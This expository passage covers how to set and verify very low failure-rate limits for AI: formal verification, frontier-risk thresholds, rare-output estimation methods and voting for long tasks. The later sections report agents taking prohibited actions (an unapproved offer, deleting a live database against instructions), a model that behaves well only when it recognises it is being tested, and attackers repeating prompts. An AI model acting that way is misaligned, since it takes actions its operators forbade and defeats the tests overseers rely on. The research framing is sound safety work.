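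The first stage does not depend on RoMA. A regulator could set a limit per encounter, specify the mix of encounters, and have an independent laboratory test the system on encounters the developer has never seen, with no failures allowed. This would be slower and more expensive than adding noise to photographs. A limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters would require about 46,000 tests, as many as engineers ran on the Sizewell B software.

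### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification could avoid sampling. A program called a verifier either proves mathematically that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a given region or finds an input for which it doesn't. A proof covers all of the region's infinitely many inputs, so it needs no confidence level.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate a table of recommended manoeuvres, which cut the storage needed from about two gigabytes to a few megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

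Guy Katz and colleagues checked whether these networks follow certain rules in their 2017 paper *Reluplex*. One rule was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They proved that most of the networks follow this rule. They also found inputs that make a network break some other rules, which a developer can use to correct it.

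The proofs are difficult because each neuron in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of states. Reluplex avoids checking most of them, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Measuring how often a network breaks a rule is harder than finding out whether it ever does. In the 2025 validation study, the exact method ran for 24 hours on each of five ACAS Xu networks without finishing. RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes per network and estimated that between 0.8% and 2.8% of inputs broke the rule. Levy and Perl mention ACAS Xu when they describe how closely RoMA matched the exact results, but the exact method produced no results for these networks.

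For some tasks, formal verification can handle networks larger than the few thousand neurons that Levy and colleagues give as its practical limit. Tools in the annual neural-network verification competition, such as α,β-CROWN, have handled image networks with millions of parameters when the property to be proved is simple and covers a small range of inputs. Typically they prove that no slight change to one particular image alters the network's answer. Researchers have also applied formal verification to an Airbus network that classifies objects on runways, and found the network much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Proofs about the general behaviour of the largest language models, which have billions of parameters, are still far from possible, and Levy and colleagues give this as a reason to use statistics instead.

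Certifying the emergency brake would take more than larger verifiers. The inputs to ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so engineers can write a rule about an aircraft straight ahead. No complete rule exists for pedestrians, or for people near a factory robot. A developer could prove that the network recognises 10,000 photographed pedestrians despite any slight change to the images, but the proofs would not guarantee that it recognises a new one. The developer would again need sampling to estimate how often new pedestrians fall outside the proofs.

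### Numerical limits for the most capable AI

Some researchers want similar limits on the risk that the most capable general-purpose AI causes a catastrophe. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. At present, regulators or outside critics often have to show that a system is dangerous. The paper uses nuclear safety as one of its models. The US nuclear regulator's safety goals include a guideline that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

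Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, proposed sorting AI systems into tiers in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), based on how strong they are in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems strong in two of these would need a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Systems strong in all three would need stricter guarantees, and Aguirre would prohibit those above a certain amount of computing power. Authorities would still have to decide what level of risk to authorise.

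Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, has suggested that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled approving the first nuclear test once the estimated odds of igniting the atmosphere were slightly below one in three million.

The main objection is that any such number would be a guess. Physicists could use known reaction rates to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Reactor engineers have failure data for pumps and valves, and aviation regulators had accident records when they chose their limits. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and published expert estimates of the risk range from far below 1% to more than 90%. Levy and Perl acknowledge a milder form of the problem even for ordinary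 high-risk uses, some of which have no accident record to base a limit on.

Testing cannot realistically show that a system's catastrophe rate is below one in a million per year, because reaching 95% confidence would take three million system-years without a catastrophe. A developer might instead multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that a model attempts something disastrous, a 1-in-100 chance that monitoring misses it and a 1-in-100 chance that nobody can stop it in time, the product is one in a million. But each of these figures is uncertain, and multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent, when a model capable enough to evade monitoring may also be harder to stop.

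Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think companies should state how much risk is too much, because this gives their decisions a principled basis. But they consider risk estimates too unreliable to use directly in deciding whether to release a model. They suggest that companies use the risk limits to help set capability thresholds, such as how much help a model can give someone building a weapon, and base most decisions on those. Testers can measure capabilities much more easily than the probability of a catastrophe. The link between the two still depends on expert judgement, so passing a capability test would not show that the risk was below one in a million.

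## Language models: estimating failures too rare to observe

At a failure rate of one in a million answers, a service that gives a billion answers a day would fail a thousand times a day. Long tasks also require very low failure rates. If a language model works through a million steps, each depending on the one before, and each step fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the model finishes without an error only 37% of the time.

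Current language models fail simple tasks often enough that researchers can estimate the failure rate by counting failures in a test. Some harmful outputs are so rare that a test of practical size would probably contain none, and researchers have tried to estimate their rate in other ways.

### What counts as a failure

Failure is harder to define for an open-ended answer than for a person detector, which either misses a person or does not. An answer can be correct but leave out an important warning, or be harmless when given to a chemistry student but useful to someone planning a poisoning. The same correct answer can also take thousands of forms, so a tester cannot simply compare it with a stored one.

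Testers often use a second model to judge the first model's output. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), suggest defining "writes buggy code" as the event that another model answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This definition is exact, but the measured rate then includes the judging model's mistakes, just as it includes wrong labels in eye screening.

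### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

Short questions with clear answers avoid most of this difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 136 such questions, each with three close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of four people answered it correctly and at least one existing model got it wrong in four tries. Each model answered all 544 prompts six times.

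Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when asked each of a question's four versions four times. They estimate it from the six runs of each version. If a model answers a version correctly *c* times, the chance that four of its six runs, picked at random, are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4). This is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and zero for fewer. The score for a question is the product of these values for its four versions, so one wrong answer in 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

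The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. The table shows the best model from each of three companies and the weakest of the 18. Its last column gives the score that 16 independent runs at the single-try rate would produce.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 | 16 out of 16 if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
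| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The real scores are much higher than those in the last column because failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8% on one try and only 97.9% when one success in four tries is enough, so it nearly always fails the same few prompts. These failures are systematic, so asking again doesn't help. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from prompts a model never got right, and the rest came from variation between runs.

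Models from different companies share some of these failures. In one set of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total. A second model built by another team is therefore a weaker check than it appears, as was the case with Knight and Leveson's programs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate of 2.2% per answer is about 22,000 times a one-in-a-million limit. Its failure rate on everyday questions is probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that had defeated earlier models. The exam also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual human raters without tools got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested people repeatedly on the variants.

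Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about rare failures. By the rule for failure-free tests, 3,264 correct answers would give an upper limit of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ failures per answer at 95% confidence, or 5.5 × 10⁻³ if the six runs of a prompt count as one trial. Grading errors occur at a similar rate. An audit found that 3% of the answers the judge model had marked wrong were possibly correct, which is about 0.3% of all answers.

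### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An agent is a model that carries out tasks using software tools. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday work in an organisation. The best agent, running on GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 68% of tasks on a single run. It attempted 94 tasks three times each, succeeding at least once on 84% of them and every time on only 50%. On 32 tasks, some runs succeeded and others failed, and on half of those tasks a failed run did something the task prohibited. In one case, the agent made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

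The pattern of failures matters as well as the rate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on business tasks that each agent attempted 20 times:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79% | 48% |
| Kimi-K3 | 94% | 18% |

Claude Opus 5 failed every attempt at about a fifth of the tasks, and an operator who knows which ones can give them to someone else. Kimi-K3's failures are closer to random. Such failures are worse for anyone who relies on a single run, but they are easier to correct by running the task several times, provided someone can tell which result is right.

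Consistency has improved slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, rose only slightly. Results varied even when the researchers turned off random word selection, which they did where they could. They suggest causes such as rounding differences that depend on server load. Most agents handled deliberate faults in their tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

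### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Researchers can compute the probability that a language model will produce a particular harmful output, even if that output never appears in a test. This is possible because the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it calculates. Two queries that don't produce the harmful output in a test may still have different probabilities of producing it, such as 10⁻⁶ for one and 10⁻¹² for the other.

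Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict what will happen when many more people use the model. They give each query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its probability of producing the bad output. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, says that for many distributions the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially. If S(ψ) is that share, then in the tail

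ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score exceeded by one query in *n* has S = 1/*n*, so it is

Q(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(*n*))). (The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in the second formula, which does not follow from the first.)

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The value of −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83, and repeating that factor gives the forecasts:

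| Number of queries | Probability of the bad output for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ (measured) |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 billion | 2.1 × 10⁻² |

The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test measurements. If the second measurement were 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the last figure would be about 8% instead of 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of those queries to forecast results for much larger sets. They compared the method with a log-normal one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 50 means the forecast was typically 50 times too high or too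 low.

| Quantity forecast | Error, extreme-value method | Error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad output in all the answers | 20 | 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but some of its forecasts must have been very poor. For the highest probability, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of at least 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

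A factor of ten is large in functional safety, where it spans a whole SIL band. The method also gives a best estimate without a confidence level, so it cannot replace a failure-free test as evidence that a system meets a limit.

The main tests used the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence. Other wordings can be just as harmful, so the researchers also sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query from a smaller model and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, but so few samples can measure only fairly common failures.

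The forecast assumes that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail, and that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use. A rare kind of query that behaves quite differently would not affect the fitted line if none were sampled. The largest extrapolation the researchers checked was about a thousandfold, while using 1,000 queries to forecast for a billion would be a millionfold one.

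### Searching for rare outputs

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler problem whose true answer they could measure. They fed random text of eight kinds, such as Python code and Spanish words, to small language models with one, two or four layers. The goal was to estimate how often a model rated one particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true rates by running 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ per input. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, usually too few to see the event even once by ordinary sampling.

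One approach was importance sampling, which robotaxi developers use for rare crashes. The researchers sampled inputs so that tokens pushing the model towards the event appeared more often. The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the network's internal values just before the output for 65,000 ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of them in which the event would occur. This approach can give an estimate even if no one has found an input that causes the event.

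Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but it can badly underestimate the risk. If its search finds no failures, the estimate is zero and the system looks perfectly safe. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but one can estimate how often the code appears by treating the outputs as random.

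Activation extrapolation fails in a different way, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be, particularly for extreme values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this mostly produces overestimates. They also criticised the earlier comparison because Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would know in practice.

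A newer method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ is the product of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the cases closest to the event, makes varied copies of them, and measures how many get closer still. It was more accurate than activation extrapolation on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, which a safety assessor would probably also prefer to underestimating.

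Other researchers have applied importance sampling to harmful answers from larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal values so that it gives unsafe answers more often, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method needed fewer samples than ordinary testing to reach the same accuracy, and the advantage was greater for rarer failures.

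The method works only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) examines this condition. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second once in 10 million answers. In 10,000 samples, the second kind will almost certainly not appear, and the estimate will be 10⁻⁶, half the true total. If it does appear once, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 10⁻³, 500 times the true total.

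### A million steps without an error

Researchers have made a language model extremely reliable in one special case. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

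Each move went to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The call supplied the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. About one answer in 1,000 was wrong, so a single unchecked chain of calls would usually fail within a few thousand moves.

For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. Let *p* be the probability that one answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree. The probability that a required lead of *k* votes selects the right move is

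1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* at 0.999, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Error rate per move | Chance of completing the puzzle without an error |
|---|---|---|
| One (no real vote) | 10⁻³ | Effectively zero |
| Two | 10⁻⁶ | 35% |
| Three | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |

The system made every move correctly. That single run supports an upper limit of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ errors per move at 95% confidence, so the much lower figure of 10⁻⁹ depends on the formula and its assumption that errors are independent.

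Meyerson and colleagues had some evidence that errors were independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. If the model always failed on the same moves, about ten would have been. But in the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced the problem, because such answers often came from confused reasoning.

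One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the researchers published, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The right move eventually won, but when most answers share a mistake, voting makes that mistake more likely to be selected. If 55% of answers agree on the same wrong move, voting selects it 65% of the time with a required lead of three votes and 88% of the time with a lead of ten. To complete the puzzle reliably, the model can therefore be usually wrong on no more than about one move in a million. Voting over successive images of an airport sign has the same weakness.

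The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every move has one correct answer, so votes can be compared exactly, and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand by checking the model's answers against a known solution. Each call started afresh, so earlier confusion did not carry over. The researchers also supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. Most real work is not already divided into steps like these, and two good answers to an open question rarely match word for word. Voting on each step also ensures only that the system carries out its plan accurately, even if the plan is wrong.

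### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Estimating a software failure rate means assuming that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and fails on one in a million, or 1,000 a day. Someone who finds a prompt that always causes a failure, and sends it 1,000 times a day, doubles the number of failures without any change to the model. No test on ordinary queries would have predicted the new rate.

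Repetition also helps attackers. A prompt that works once in a million tries has an even chance of working at least once in about 700,000 tries. An operator can block a user who sends that many, but one success is enough to release dangerous information. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's responses, though they acknowledge that real attackers may do so.

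Rabanser and colleagues draw their reliability measures from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, but exclude deliberate attacks. They also accept that an agent can score well while pursuing goals its user does not share. They argue that reliability is still worth measuring because ordinary mistakes already do damage, and cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. This is a good reason to measure accidental failures, but the result is not an upper limit on all failures.

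A more basic problem is that a model might recognise when it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. If such a model also recognised safety tests, three million tests without a failure would show only how it behaves when tested. This would make a numerical limit on catastrophes from the most capable AI especially hard to verify.

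They suggest defining a range of inputs wide enough that anything the model might receive in use has some probability, however small, and then estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over that range. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident. A probability above zero would show that the behaviour exists, but it would not be a failure rate in service, because the inputs would not match the operational profile. Importance sampling might never find the clue that triggers the behaviour. Activation extrapolation does not need to find it, but Wu and Hilton tested that method only on models with up to four layers and on outputs of a single token.

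Restricting what an agent can do reduces the risk of harm, whatever causes the failure. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot easily delete it, whether it makes a mistake, follows an attacker's instructions or behaves differently than it did in tests. Engineers can check the permission system much as they check other conventional software, although a capable agent might find a way around it. Permissions are less useful when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a poison, because blocking such text usually requires another model to judge it.
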